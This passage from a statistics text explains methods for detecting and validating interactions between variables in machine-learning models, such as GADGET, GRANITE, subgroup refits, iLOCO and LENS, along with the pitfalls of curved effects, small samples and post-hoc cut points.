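*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduces one such algorithm, GADGET. Like REPID, it starts with one prediction curve per case for a chosen variable. It shifts each curve to average zero, which removes the main effects of the other variables. If the chosen variable has no interactions, the curves now coincide. GADGET then tries every possible split on every candidate moderator, measures how far the curves in each part lie from that part's average curve, and keeps the split with the smallest total distance. It repeats this within each part until another split would reduce the distance too little.

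The paper tests this on 500 simulated cases where the slope of x1 is 3 if x3 is positive and −3 otherwise. A neural network learned this pattern, and the average curve for x1 was nearly flat, as in the example of the two drugs. GADGET split the data once, at an x3 of about zero, and within each side the curves for individual cases became nearly identical. REPID is a special case of GADGET that handles one variable of interest. GADGET can search for regions that suit several variables at once, and it also works with accumulated local effects and Shapley values.

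*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) generalizes GADGET and several similar methods. Its premise is that different explanations of a model disagree when variables interact or are correlated. For example, the curve for an individual case can differ from the average curve. GRANITE searches for regions in which the explanations agree.

For bike rentals, GRANITE divided the data mainly into working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, and other days, when they peak in the afternoon. Across three kinds of model, one split left 26% to 30% of the disagreement between individual and average curves, two levels of splits left 10% to 12%, and three levels left 3% to 4%. GRANITE can also search for regions where correlated inputs distort the average curves less. With that search, three levels of splits left 11% to 16% of the disagreement.

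Herbinger and colleagues note that the method works best when effects change abruptly. If they change smoothly, it may need many regions. For the product x1 · x2 with x2 spread evenly over its range, cutting x2 into K equal regions leaves 1/K² of the variance in the slope of x1. Two regions leave 25%, and ten leave 1%. GRANITE can reduce the number of regions by allowing pairwise interactions within each one. In the bike data, a single split on working days was then enough, with an interaction between hour and temperature in each region.

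Model-based trees search for subgroups in the data instead of in a fitted model. They first fit one simple model, such as a regression of exam results on tutoring, to all the recorded outcomes. They then sort the cases by each candidate moderator and test whether the coefficients change as the moderator increases. If they do, the algorithm splits the data on the moderator with the strongest change, at the point where two separate regressions fit best, and repeats the process in each part. Every final subgroup has its own regression, so the tree is a series of subgroup refits in which the algorithm chooses the splits.

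### Explaining a model by region, and refitting on data

GADGET and GRANITE sort the predictions of a single fitted model into regions, without refitting. They can therefore show that the model contains an interaction, but they cannot test whether the data support it. Suppose the true slope of tutoring is 0.35 in both age groups, but the model has learned slopes of 0.55 and 0.15 from noise. Explaining the model by region will give 0.55 and 0.15 however many pupils the analyst adds, because the predictions contain no new outcomes. A refit on new outcomes will give about 0.35 in both groups, with an error that shrinks as the number of pupils grows.

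Checking an explanation of a model on new cases is therefore not enough to test whether an interaction is real. Herbinger and colleagues chose the regions in the bike data with one set of cases and measured the remaining disagreement on another. This shows that the regions also describe the model for cases the search had not used. But the same model made the predictions for both sets, so any noise it had learned was in both.

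An analyst who fits a model-based tree to recorded outcomes is searching the data, while one who fits it to a black box's predictions, a form of distillation, is only describing the black box. These two uses are easy to confuse. Ordinary significance tests are misleading in the second case because predictions lack the noise of real outcomes, so even a tiny interaction can look highly significant.

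A split found by searching recorded outcomes still needs a separate test. The algorithm chose the moderator and cut point because the difference between the subgroups was large there, so an estimate from the same cases will exaggerate that difference. The analyst can search one half of the data, write down the split, and estimate the difference in the other half.

Regional explanations are useful for the first two steps of a subgroup refit because they can suggest a moderator, a cut point and the size of the difference before the analyst looks at any new outcomes. For the bike model, the analyst would write down the predicted curves for working days and other days, then use a later year's rentals to fit a new hour-of-day curve for each group. Comparing the two new curves tests whether the interaction appears in the data.

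## When a subgroup refit gives the wrong answer

A subgroup refit can show a difference when there is no interaction, and it can miss an interaction that exists. False confirmation often occurs when the refit uses a straight line to model a curved effect.

### A curve that looks like an interaction

Suppose the outcome Y is X² plus random noise, where X and Z are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Z has no effect on Y, so X and Z do not interact. An analyst who suspects that Z is a moderator fits a straight line of Y on X to the cases with Z = z, for several values of z.

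Among the cases with Z = z, X is normal with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². We can write it as X = ρz + U, where U has mean 0. Then

X² = ρ²z² + 2ρzU + U².

The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of this expression with U, divided by the variance of U. The term ρ²z² is constant within the subgroup, and U² is uncorrelated with U because U is symmetric around zero. Only 2ρzU contributes, so

slope at Z = z: 2ρz.

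If ρ is 0.5, the slope equals z, so it is −1 when z = −1 and +1 when z = 1. X therefore appears to lower the outcome in one subgroup and raise it in the other, although the same parabola applies to everyone. The slopes differ because people with z = −1 have an average X of −0.5, where the parabola falls, and people with z = 1 have an average X of 0.5, where it rises.

Broader subgroups give a similar result. If the analyst splits the data at Z = 0, the slopes are −0.83 and +0.83. More data will not help, because the estimates will only get closer to these values. *Interacting With Curves* warns that the slope can also have the wrong sign for individuals. Someone with z = −1 and X = 0.5 is on the rising side of the parabola, where the slope is +1, but the line fitted to that subgroup has a slope of −1.

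Step 1 of the procedure does not expose the error, because a black box that had learned X² perfectly would also produce slopes of −1 and +1.

Fitting a curve in each subgroup fixes this. If the analyst fits a + bX + cX², the estimates will be close to a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1 at every value of z, so the curves will be nearly identical. But the curve has to be flexible enough. If the outcome were X³, the same quadratic fit would give X² a coefficient of 3ρz, which again changes with z. A generalized additive model estimates the shape from the data, so the analyst does not have to guess it.

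The comparison also needs values of X that occur in both subgroups. With ρ = 0.5, X has a standard deviation of 0.87 within each subgroup, so the subgroups at z = −1 and z = 1 overlap a lot. With ρ = 0.9, the subgroup averages of X are −0.9 and 0.9 and the standard deviation is only 0.44, so few cases can be compared.

### The dispute over binning

In a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn argued against the binning estimator, which compares effects between thirds of the data. In his example, the outcome is a parabola in X, and X and Z have a correlation of 0.5. The estimator lets the effect of X differ between bins but assumes a straight line within each bin. A regression with a product term has the same weakness. X · Z is correlated with X², so if the regression leaves out X², the product term picks up part of the curve.

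Simonsohn applied the binning estimator to 300 scenarios he had already simulated, in which X and Z had curved effects but did not interact. The estimator's false-positive rate exceeded 70% in several of them. He recommends generalized additive models instead, and says that nobody should use binning with observational data, where X and Z are usually correlated. He also found that binning gave confidence intervals about 10% wider even in experiments with straight-line effects.

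Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)*, reply that Simonsohn compared the estimates with the wrong quantity. They want to estimate the average effect of a small increase in X among people with a given Z. The parabola's slope is 2X, and people with Z = z have an average X of ρz, so the average effect is 2ρz, which matches the slopes of the fitted straight lines. Simonsohn's version of the outcome also contains −0.5X, which makes the average effect z − 0.5 when ρ is 0.5. In their view, the average effect really does increase with z.

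Hainmueller and colleagues concede part of the criticism. In this example, a regression with a product term gives −0.5 + 0.8z instead of z − 0.5. The binning estimator is also biased, but less so, and they describe it as a diagnostic tool. They prefer their kernel estimator, which fits a separate line around each value of the moderator and gives nearby cases more weight. With enough data, it recovers z − 0.5.

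Both sides are right about the quantity they have in mind. For Y = X² and ρ = 0.5, the two quantities are:

| | z = −1 | z = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect among people with that z | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Effect at X = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the second row shows whether there is an interaction. X² is a function of X alone, so the rectangle test gives zero for any two values of X and any two values of Z.

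The first row compares the groups at their actual exposure, which is the comparison the planner needed in the temperature example. If everyone's X rose by 0.1, the average outcome would rise by 0.11 among people with z = 1 and fall by 0.09 among people with z = −1. But changing a person's Z would not change how that person responds to X, and the difference between the groups would disappear if everyone started from the same X. Hainmueller and colleagues distinguish the average effect from causal moderation, in which the moderator itself changes the effect, and say that establishing causal moderation takes much stronger assumptions.

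They also object that Simonsohn's method measures the slope at a value of X that the researcher chooses. They find it confusing that, in their example, the average effect is z − z², but the slope is −z² at X = 0 and 1 − z² at X = 0.5. Both slopes show the same interaction, though, because moving z from 0 to 1 lowers the slope by 1 at either value of X. The average effect is zero at both z = 0 and z = 1, so an analyst who compared average effects in those two groups would miss the interaction. Comparing average effects can therefore cause false rejections as well as false confirmations.

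Their objection about control variables is stronger. With many controls, a researcher using a generalized additive model has to decide which curves and joint terms to include. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend methods that model both the outcome and how people come to have their value of X. For observational data with up to about 5,000 cases, they suggest versions based on the lasso, a regression that drops weak terms. For larger datasets, they suggest versions based on machine learning. These methods adjust better for controls, but they still estimate the average effect, so an analyst testing for an interaction must also compare the groups at equal values of X.

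### When straight lines answer neither question

Serrano-Serrat calculates both quantities from the same fitted curves. Let s1(x) and s0(x) be the slopes of the curves for two groups at X = x.

- **At actual exposure:** average s1 over the values of X in group 1, average s0 over the values in group 0, and subtract.
- **At equal exposure:** subtract s0(x) from s1(x) at each x, and average the result over everyone.

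For the parabola, the slope is 2x in both subgroups, so the slopes are the same at equal exposure. If the moderator is continuous, the analyst can split the data into thirds by moderator value, fit a separate curve in each, and compare the lowest third with the highest.

Serrano-Serrat applied this to about 155,000 working-age Europeans surveyed between 2002 and 2015, to test whether education changes how exposure to industrial robots affects attitudes to immigration. In straight-line fits, one standard deviation more exposure raised anti-immigration attitudes by 0.11 standard deviations more among highly educated people than among less educated people. In curved fits, the difference was 0.33 when the groups were compared at their actual exposure, and close to zero when they were compared at equal exposure.

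The effect of robots flattens as exposure grows, and highly educated people have less exposure, so they are on the steeper part of the curve. It would be wrong to conclude from the 0.11 that education makes people react more strongly. Using it to predict whose attitudes would shift most if exposure rose everywhere would underestimate the difference by two thirds.

In the parabola example, the straight lines gave the correct average effect, but only because X was normally distributed within each subgroup. A regression line gives more weight to stretches where X varies a lot. In one of Serrano-Serrat's simulations, X has a long right tail and the same distribution in both groups. In one group, the slope is −1 over the lowest three quarters of the X values and +1 over the rest. In the other group, X has no effect. The difference in average slope is −0.5 at both actual and equal exposure, but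 the straight-line estimates of it were positive on average. Analysts should therefore plot the difference between the slopes at each value of X before averaging it, which also reveals differences with opposite signs that an average can hide.

### Testing whether curves could explain an interaction

Matuschek and Kliegl (2017), in *On the ambiguity of interaction and nonlinear main effects*, propose a test for interactions that curved main effects might explain:

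1. Fit an additive model with a smooth curve for each of the two variables.
2. Regress its residuals on the product of the variables.

If the product's coefficient is no longer significant, they call the interaction ambiguous. In simulations with 1,000 cases, a parabola and a correlation of about 0.45, the product's average t-value (read like a z value) was 3.84 in an ordinary regression and 0.12 in the two-step test.

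Adding squared terms to the regression also works for the parabola example but fails for other shapes. For example, when the outcome was X³ and Z was 4X² plus noise, X and Z were uncorrelated but still dependent. A regression that included X² gave the product term a t-value of 4.14, compared with 0.34 in the two-step test.

The real-data example uses a survey of 7,748 young Americans. The outcome is how many years of education they expected to complete, and the question is whether the effects of their mother's and father's education reinforce each other. The correlation between the two parents' education levels is 0.67.

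| How the analysis treats each parent's education | Coefficient of the product | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.017 | 11.8 |
| Straight lines and squares | −0.012 | −3.8 |
| Smooth curves, then residuals | −0.002 | −1.5 |

Depending on the method, the two effects reinforce each other, weaken each other or simply add.

But the two-step test also shrinks real interactions, because the curves in step 1 absorb part of them. When Matuschek and Kliegl simulated a true interaction with a coefficient of 1, the test estimated 0.45. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the share that survives is

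((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))²,

which is 0.44 when ρ is 0.45 and only 0.14 when ρ is 0.67. Parents' education is not normally distributed, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that a real interaction of −0.012 would appear in the test as about −0.0017. That is close to the −0.002 in the last row of the table. The last row is therefore hardly evidence against the interaction in the row above it.

Matuschek and Kliegl acknowledge that their test can detect ambiguity but cannot prove that an interaction is spurious. An analyst who wants to know the interaction's size can also fit smooth curves to the product and use the residuals from that fit in step 2. This removes the shrinkage because both sides of the regression then contain only what the curves cannot explain.

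Some interactions pass even the original test. In a study of where readers of Uighur, a Turkic language, fix their eyes within a word, the coefficient for the interaction between word length and the distance the eye jumped to reach the word changed only from about −40 to −35. Another interaction, between word length and suffix length, disappeared.

X² and X · Z imply different outcomes for people with the same X and different Z, so data on enough such people will distinguish the two terms. If such people are rare, the best remedy short of an experiment is to look for more of them, such as children with one highly educated parent and one who left school early. Matuschek and Kliegl say that statistics alone cannot resolve the ambiguity and that researchers need an experiment in which the variables are independent, but this is too strong for large samples.

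### Curved control variables

Controls can also have curved effects. Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath, in *The Consequences of Model Misspecification for the Estimation of Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, simulated a treatment whose effect rises steadily with the moderator. A control variable had a correlation of 0.5 with the moderator and a curved effect on the outcome, but the analysis modeled that effect as a straight line. A test based on the binning estimator then rejected the steady rise in 86.5% of 1,000 data sets, when it should have rejected it in only 5%. Letting the control interact with the moderator lowered the rate only to 66%, while adding squared terms solved the problem.

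The treatment in this simulation was independent of the moderator and the control, so leaving out the control's curve cannot bias the treatment's estimated effects. The false rejections must come from the moderator's own relationship with the outcome, which looks curved when the analysis leaves out the control's curve. An analyst should therefore test only the terms that contain the treatment. If the treatment were correlated with the control, its estimated effects could be biased too.

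Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath suggest first thinking about which controls could have curved effects, then using a version of the lasso to choose which squared and product terms to add. They warn that such methods can also remove real interactions.

### Too few cases to see the difference

A refit can also fail to find a real interaction because the subgroups are too small. Suppose a slope estimated from all n cases has a standard error of s. Each half of the data has n/2 cases, so the slope within it has a standard error of √2 · s. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is

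√(2s² + 2s²) = 2s.

If the difference is also half as large as the average slope, the ratio of the difference to its standard error is only a quarter of the same ratio for the average slope. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so detecting the difference as reliably as the average slope takes 4² = 16 times as much data. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

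The multiple depends on how much the effects differ:

| Effects in the two halves | Difference | Data needed, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | the same |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 4 times |
| 1.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 16 times |
| 1.125 and 0.875 | 0.25 | 64 times |

The factor also depends on the scale used to measure the interaction. *Interaction analyses* (Baranger, 2019) gives a factor of 4 for an interaction half the size of the main effect and 16 for one a quarter of the size. Baranger measures both effects as correlations, and an interaction half the size of the main effect on that scale corresponds to the second row of the table.

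Halving the size of an interaction quadruples the sample needed to detect it, whichever scale researchers use. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists total samples of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 for interactions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 standard deviations. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* bases its recommendations on whether the moderator reverses an effect, removes it or only weakens it, which is the hardest case to detect. According to an older Data Colada post, if the original study of an effect had 100 participants, showing that a moderator reduces the effect by 70% requires 800.

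*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) describes a study that has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect, where the interaction is half as large. That chance requires a main effect of 2.8 standard errors. The interaction is half the size and its standard error is twice as large, so it is only 0.7 standard errors. Out of 1,000 such studies, about 108 would report a significant interaction, and about 4 of those would get its direction wrong. Every significant estimate would overstate the interaction's size by a factor of at least 1.96/0.7 = 2.8.

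Unequal subgroups need even more data. If one subgroup has only 10% of the cases, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 times that of the pooled slope, and an interaction half the size of the main effect takes about 44 times as much data to detect as the main effect does.

The obvious remedy is to calculate the required sample before the refit, as in the tutoring example.

Another remedy is to use more of the information in a continuous moderator. If the effect of X changes linearly with a normally distributed moderator that is independent of X, splitting at the median keeps about 64% of the information that a product term would use. Comparing the outer thirds keeps about 79%, even though it ignores a third of the cases. A product term is the most efficient choice, but only if the change is linear.

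### Cut points chosen after looking

Suppose tutoring has the same effect at every age. An analyst tries every age between the 10th and 90th percentiles as a cut point and reports the one that gives the largest difference in effect between the two age groups. This difference will pass the usual 5% test about half the time, according to a standard approximation. Trying different moderators also raises the false positive rate. If an analyst tests ten independent moderators and there are no interactions, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

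The older Data Colada post suggests this is the main reason so many small studies of interactions have "worked". In its imaginary example, a researcher gets a disappointing p-value of 0.14, splits the data at the fathers' median age, and gets 0.048.

Analysts can avoid the problem by choosing the cut point in advance or by using the whole range of the moderator. Those who search for a cut point in one half of the data and estimate the difference in the other can also swap the halves and combine the two estimates, as Serrano-Serrat does to choose the shape of a curve. This uses nearly all the data for estimation, but the halves may select different cut points, and the combined estimate then describes a mixture of two splits.

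Reading an effect off a plot at many values of the moderator raises the same problem, because ordinary confidence intervals apply to one value at a time. Liu and colleagues recommend a wider band. Their software re-estimates the curve on many resamples of the data and finds a band that contains the entire curve in 95% of them. In the experiment on partisanship and anger, the effect was distinguishable from zero above about 0.25 on the party identity scale using this band, and above about 0.2 using ordinary intervals. As in the tutoring example, neither threshold is evidence of an interaction.

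### Refitting on the training data

Even with a cut point chosen in advance, the refit can be biased if it uses the same data the analyst used to find the interaction. Suppose tutoring interacts with none of 20 independent moderators, and the analyst picks the one with the largest apparent difference in the model. If the model has closely fit the noise in its training data, a refit on that data will find a significant difference whenever any of the 20 is significant by chance, which happens 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of the time. A refit on new data will find one 5% of the time.

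A model can predict new data well because of its main effects and still contain a false interaction, so good accuracy does not show that the interaction is real.

The remedy is step 3 of the procedure, using new data. If there are too few cases for that, the analyst can train a model on one half of the data, extract an interaction and refit on the other half, then repeat with the halves swapped. Related cases should stay in the same half. If pupils from the same class are in both halves, an unusually good tutor could create the same pattern in each, and the halves would agree for a reason that does not apply to other classes.

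### Logistic coefficients and unexplained variation

For yes-or-no outcomes, the simple model is usually a logistic regression. A variable's coefficient can differ between two groups even if the variable has the same effect on everyone's log-odds, because unexplained variation in the outcome shrinks the coefficient and can be larger in one group than in the other.

Suppose tutoring raises every pupil's log-odds of passing an exam by 1. All pupils in group A have a 50% chance of passing without tutoring. Group B contains equal numbers of weak and strong pupils, but the data do not show which pupils are weak. Tutoring is assigned at random.

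| | Group A | Group B, weak pupils | Group B, strong pupils | Group B, all pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without tutoring | 50.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Pass rate with tutoring | 73.1% | 26.9% | 95.3% | 61.1% |
| Change in log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The refit gives a coefficient of 1.00 in group A and 0.45 in group B. Both groups start from the same pass rate, so a difference in starting rates cannot explain the gap between the coefficients.

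Refitting a logistic regression on subgroups can give the wrong answer because the model measures effects relative to the unexplained variation. Suppose pupils pass if an underlying score exceeds a threshold, tutoring raises the score by β, and the noise in the score follows a standard logistic distribution scaled by σ. The coefficient on tutoring is then β/σ, so doubling the noise halves it. In a linear regression of the score, more noise would increase the standard error but leave the slope at β.

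A black box trained only on tutoring and group would learn the same difference, and the difference would appear again in new data. The interaction that the refit finds on the log-odds scale is therefore really in these data. But it would be wrong to conclude that tutoring raises the log-odds less for an individual pupil in group B.

If the exam scores are available, the analyst should fit those instead of pass or fail and compare the slopes. The analyst can also add variables that explain the remaining variation. In this example, including earlier grades that identify the weak and strong pupils would give a coefficient of 1 in both groups. If neither is possible, the analyst can report the changes in the pass rate, 23 percentage points in group A and 11 in group B. These show how many more pupils pass in each group, but not why the groups differ. If all the other coefficients are also smaller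 in group B by about the same factor, greater unexplained variation is a simpler explanation than a separate interaction for every variable.

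## Other refits: without the interaction, with it, or on new data

A subgroup refit keeps the form of a simple model but fits it to different cases. Other checks change the model, the outcomes or the training data. Each tests something different, such as whether an interaction improves predictions or whether a second model would also learn it.

### Barring a model from using the pair

If two variables interact, a model that cannot represent the interaction should predict worse than one that can. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) test for this in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*. They train one model without restrictions and another that can use both variables but not an interaction between them. They measure each model's typical error on held-out cases, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. They count the pair as interacting if the restricted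 model's error exceeds the unrestricted model's by more than three standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the unrestricted model's error across ten training runs.

Noise can hide an interaction even when the restriction works perfectly. In the interacting table from the first section, the best additive approximation has a typical error of 9.4, and the predictions have a standard deviation of 19.7. Without noise, the difference is 9.4/19.7 = 0.48. If the outcomes also contain noise with a standard deviation of 20, the error is 22.1 without the interaction and 20 with it, and the difference shrinks to 0.075.

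The restriction must not harm the model in any other way, which rules out many algorithms. In a single decision tree, two variables can interact only if they appear on the same branch, so preventing the interaction means forbidding the tree from splitting on one below the other. If the tree splits on the stronger variable at the top, the weaker one can no longer appear anywhere, and accuracy falls even if the variables do not interact.

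Additive Groves avoid this problem by summing trees, each fitted to what the others leave unexplained. For the restricted model, the algorithm trains two versions of every tree, one without the first variable and one without the second, and keeps the more accurate version. Both variables can still contribute, but only in separate trees.

In a simulation with 28 candidate pairs, the test found six interactions, missed two weak ones and reported no false ones. In records of house finches, it found that year interacts with latitude and longitude, which fits the slow spread of an eye disease among the birds. The test is less informative when even the unrestricted model predicts badly. *Detecting and Interpreting Variable Interactions in Observational Ornithology Data* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2009) describes bird data so noisy that models barely beat a baseline, so a restriction can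 reduce their accuracy only slightly.

Correlated variables can also hide an interaction. If x3 is almost a copy of x2, a model barred from combining x1 and x2 can combine x1 and x3 instead, and its accuracy hardly falls. Sorokina and colleagues therefore first remove variables the model doesn't need. The order of removal determines which copy remains, so the test may find the interaction but attribute it to the wrong variable.

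### Refitting on outcomes without interactions

An algorithm can produce a sizeable interaction score from data that contain no interactions. Friedman and Popescu's method in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* estimates how large such scores get:

1. Fit an additive model to the real data.
2. Create artificial outcomes by adding noise to the additive model's predictions.
3. Train the full model on the artificial outcomes, with the same settings as before, and compute the interaction statistic.
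4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compare the real statistic with the artificial ones.

The artificial data keep the real inputs, including their correlations, and approximate the real main effects. This matters because a rule that combines several variables may reflect only the main effects of correlated variables, as *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) points out.

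The method can still detect an interaction where none exists. Sorokina and colleagues generated five data sets from the additive function x1² + x2² and compared each with 50 artificial data sets. In three of the five, the statistic for the real data was more than three standard deviations from the average for the artificial data.

Testing many pairs this way takes an enormous number of refits. If the real statistic exceeds all B artificial ones, its rank gives a p-value of 1/(B + 1), and no smaller value is possible. With 50 variables there are 1,225 pairs, so some correction for multiple tests is necessary. Gao and Sun use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected false discovery proportion however the tests depend on each other. At the 5% level, it can keep k of m pairs only if their p-values are no larger than

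0.05k / (m · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)).

For three of 1,225 pairs, the sum in brackets is 7.69 and the limit is 0.000016, so B must be about 63,000. At seven seconds per refit, this takes five days. When Gao and Sun used 100 refits, the procedure kept no pairs in any of 440 runs. They therefore also calculated p-values from a normal approximation to the artificial statistics. These p-values can be much smaller, but they are only as accurate as the approximation.

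### Leaving variables out

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, measure how much worse a model predicts after retraining without one variable or without both. If Δj is the increase in error without variable j, and Δjk the increase without both j and k, the score is

Δj + Δk − Δjk.

In the interacting table, with squared errors and equal weights, leaving out x1 raises the error by 111.1, leaving out x2 raises it by 366.7, and leaving out both raises it by 388.9. The score is 111.1 + 366.7 − 388.9 = 88.9, which is the interaction energy. The interaction contributes to both single-variable increases but only once to the joint increase, so it remains after the subtraction.

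The score can also be positive when the interaction involves a third variable. If the outcome is x1 · x2 · x3, with independent values of 1 and −1, leaving out any one or two of the variables raises the error by 1. Every pair then scores 1, although no pair interacts when averaged over the third variable. This may explain a result that Little and colleagues attribute to instability. In a simulation with only a three-variable interaction, their score ranked the pair x1 and x2 first in about a quarter of the runs. We would expect roughly a third, because the three pairs should have similar scores.

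Correlation makes the score negative. For the additive function x1 + x2, where both variables are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, each can largely replace the other. Leaving out either one raises the mean squared error by 0.19 and leaving out both raises it by 3.8, so the score is −3.42. Little and colleagues use strongly negative scores to find variables that are important but correlated. Adding the interaction x1 · x2 to x1 + x2 lowers the score further, to −4.85, so a negative score is not evidence against an interaction.

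Retraining for every pair is slow, so Little and colleagues also offer a faster version. It trains thousands of small models on random subsets of the cases and variables, called minipatches. To leave a variable out, it averages only the models that never used it. For 1,000 cases and 100 variables, the faster version took 39 seconds and retraining took 738. In the three-variable simulation, the faster version almost never ranked x1 and x2 first. But each small model had only two of the ten variables, so none could contain a three-variable interaction.

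Both versions calculate the score separately for each case and use the variation between cases to produce a confidence interval. The interval can be accurate for the score and still mislead about the interaction. In the minipatch version, leaving out a variable changes how often the remaining models use every other variable, so the score may not be zero even for an additive function. In Gao and Sun's tests on additive data with 1,225 candidate pairs, this version reported about 610 interactions on average.

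### Adding the interaction to a regression

An insurer with an existing tariff mainly wants to know which interaction to add next. Havrylenko and Heger (2022), in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, start with the tariff's predicted claim rate and train a neural network to correct it:

log(new rate) = log(tariff rate) + network output.

The network's output starts at zero, so anything it learns is missing from the tariff. Havrylenko and Heger rank the pairs by the network's weights, try the top ones in small regressions, and add the best to the tariff.

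The regression needs a formula for the interaction. For two numeric variables, Havrylenko and Heger use their product with one coefficient. For two categorical variables with R and S categories, they use (R − 1)(S − 1) coefficients, which is 210 for 11 brands and 22 regions. A simple product can miss the pattern. For example, the excess claims of new B12 cars appear as a jump at one vehicle age, but a product of age and brand only gives each brand its own slope for age.

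Levy and O'Malley (2020), in *Don't dismiss logistic regression*, take candidate interactions from a random forest and add them to a logistic regression. Across 556 benchmark data sets, the forest predicted significantly better than a plain logistic regression, and adding interactions from the forest improved the regression. They argue that the regression also protects against unwarranted interactions, because an analyst can test each term before keeping it.

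As with a subgroup refit, this protection is weak if the regression uses the forest's training data. A term can also improve predictions on new cases without being an interaction. Gao and Sun tested FAST, the method Explainable Boosting Machines use to screen for interacting pairs, and chose the number of pairs by the error on held-out cases. In data with three interactions, FAST kept 20 pairs, the most they allowed. In 83% of the false pairs, one variable had a main effect that the additive part had not fully captured. The pair term improved predictions by fitting the rest of that effect.

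### Testing with Gaussian processes

*Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tests interactions without assuming a formula for them. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The model contains one such function for each variable and each pair of variables. Each function has a variance parameter that sets how far it can depart from zero, so a pair has no interaction if its variance is zero.

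To test a pair of variables, Wiecha and colleagues estimate most of the model with that variance set to zero, then examine the residuals. If cases with similar values of both variables also have similar residuals, the data contain a pattern that the other terms cannot reproduce.

In simulations with 100 cases and a 10% significance level, the test detected a product interaction 98.5% of the time and gave a false positive 10.4% of the time. A generalized additive model always detected the interaction but had a false-positive rate of 16.6%. Ordinary regression with a product term did at least as well as the new test, with a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 10.6%, because the true interaction was exactly a product. All the inputs were independent, so these simulations do not show how well the test separates interactions from the curved effects of correlated variables.

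Wiecha and colleagues also studied metals in private wells and obesity in 1,693 census tracts in North Carolina. They found interactions of arsenic with income (p = 0.035) and with lead (p = 0.044). With 11 metals and eight other variables, there are 143 pairs that include a metal. If they tested all 143 and no interaction was real, about seven would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

The arsenic and income result has other weaknesses. No tract had both high arsenic and high income. The obesity figures are also model estimates that depend heavily on demographic variables, so an interaction with income could come from that model. Wiecha and colleagues recommend treating the interactions as candidates for further study.

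### Training a second model on separate data

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, tests whether a second model learns the same interaction from different cases. It works like this:

1. Divide the data into three parts: discovery, confirmation and evaluation.
2. Train a model on the discovery part. For each pair of variables, compute the partial-dependence surface, remove the main effects, and rank the pairs by interaction energy.
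3. Train a second model on the confirmation part, with the same algorithm.
4. Compute the second model's interaction tables, taking the values of the other variables from the evaluation cases.
5. For each pair, multiply the two models' tables cell by cell, average the products, and divide by the first model's energy. This gives the share of the first model's pattern that the second reproduces.
6. Multiply this share by the pattern's strength, which is the square root of its energy. Test whether the result exceeds a minimum size.
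7. Apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to all the pairs together, and keep those that pass.

The share depends on the interaction's pattern as well as its strength. Suppose the first model has learned the interacting table, so its interaction has the rows (6.67, −6.67), (6.67, −6.67) and (−13.33, 13.33). If the second model's interaction has the rows (5, −5), (5, −5) and (−10, 10), the share is 75%. If the rows are instead (11.5, −11.5), (−11.5, 11.5) and (0, 0), the second model's interaction is as strong as the first's, but the products of matching cells sum to zero, so the share is zero.

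The minimum size is the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions. The 2% minimum is necessary because two models from the same algorithm can share a systematic mistake. For example, suppose the truth is ax1 + bx2, where both variables are 1 or −1. A tree with three leaves can split on x1, then on x2 only where x1 is 1. This adds the interaction (b/2)x1x2, which will be the same in every sample. In data with no interactions, LENS with a neural network kept an average of 403 of 1,225 pairs without the 2% minimum and none with it.

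In the French insurance split from the first section, LENS kept the interaction between vehicle age and brand, of which 78% was reproduced, and rejected the fifth-ranked pair, vehicle age and region, of which 3% was reproduced. On the log scale, the reproduced strength was 0.118 for age and brand, above the minimum of 0.038, and 0.0019 for age and region, below the minimum of 0.015. Over five splits, the reproduced share averaged 90% for age and brand and 10% for age and region, and the share for age and region never exceeded 21%.

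The result for vehicle age and brand was about 370 standard errors above the minimum. The calculation treats both trained models as fixed, so this shows only that LENS measured their agreement precisely, not that the evidence for the interaction is that strong. With other splits, the share for this pair rose as high as 106%.

The selected pairs also improved prediction. With 20,000 policies per model, the black box had an error of 0.3173 on new policies, higher than the additive model's 0.3159. Adding the pairs that LENS kept (6.6 on average) lowered the additive model's error to 0.3132, while adding the same number of pairs chosen by energy alone lowered it only to 0.3141. A model that predicts worse than an additive one can therefore still contain useful interactions, but its strongest patterns are not always the reliable ones.

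### A test with 1,225 candidate pairs

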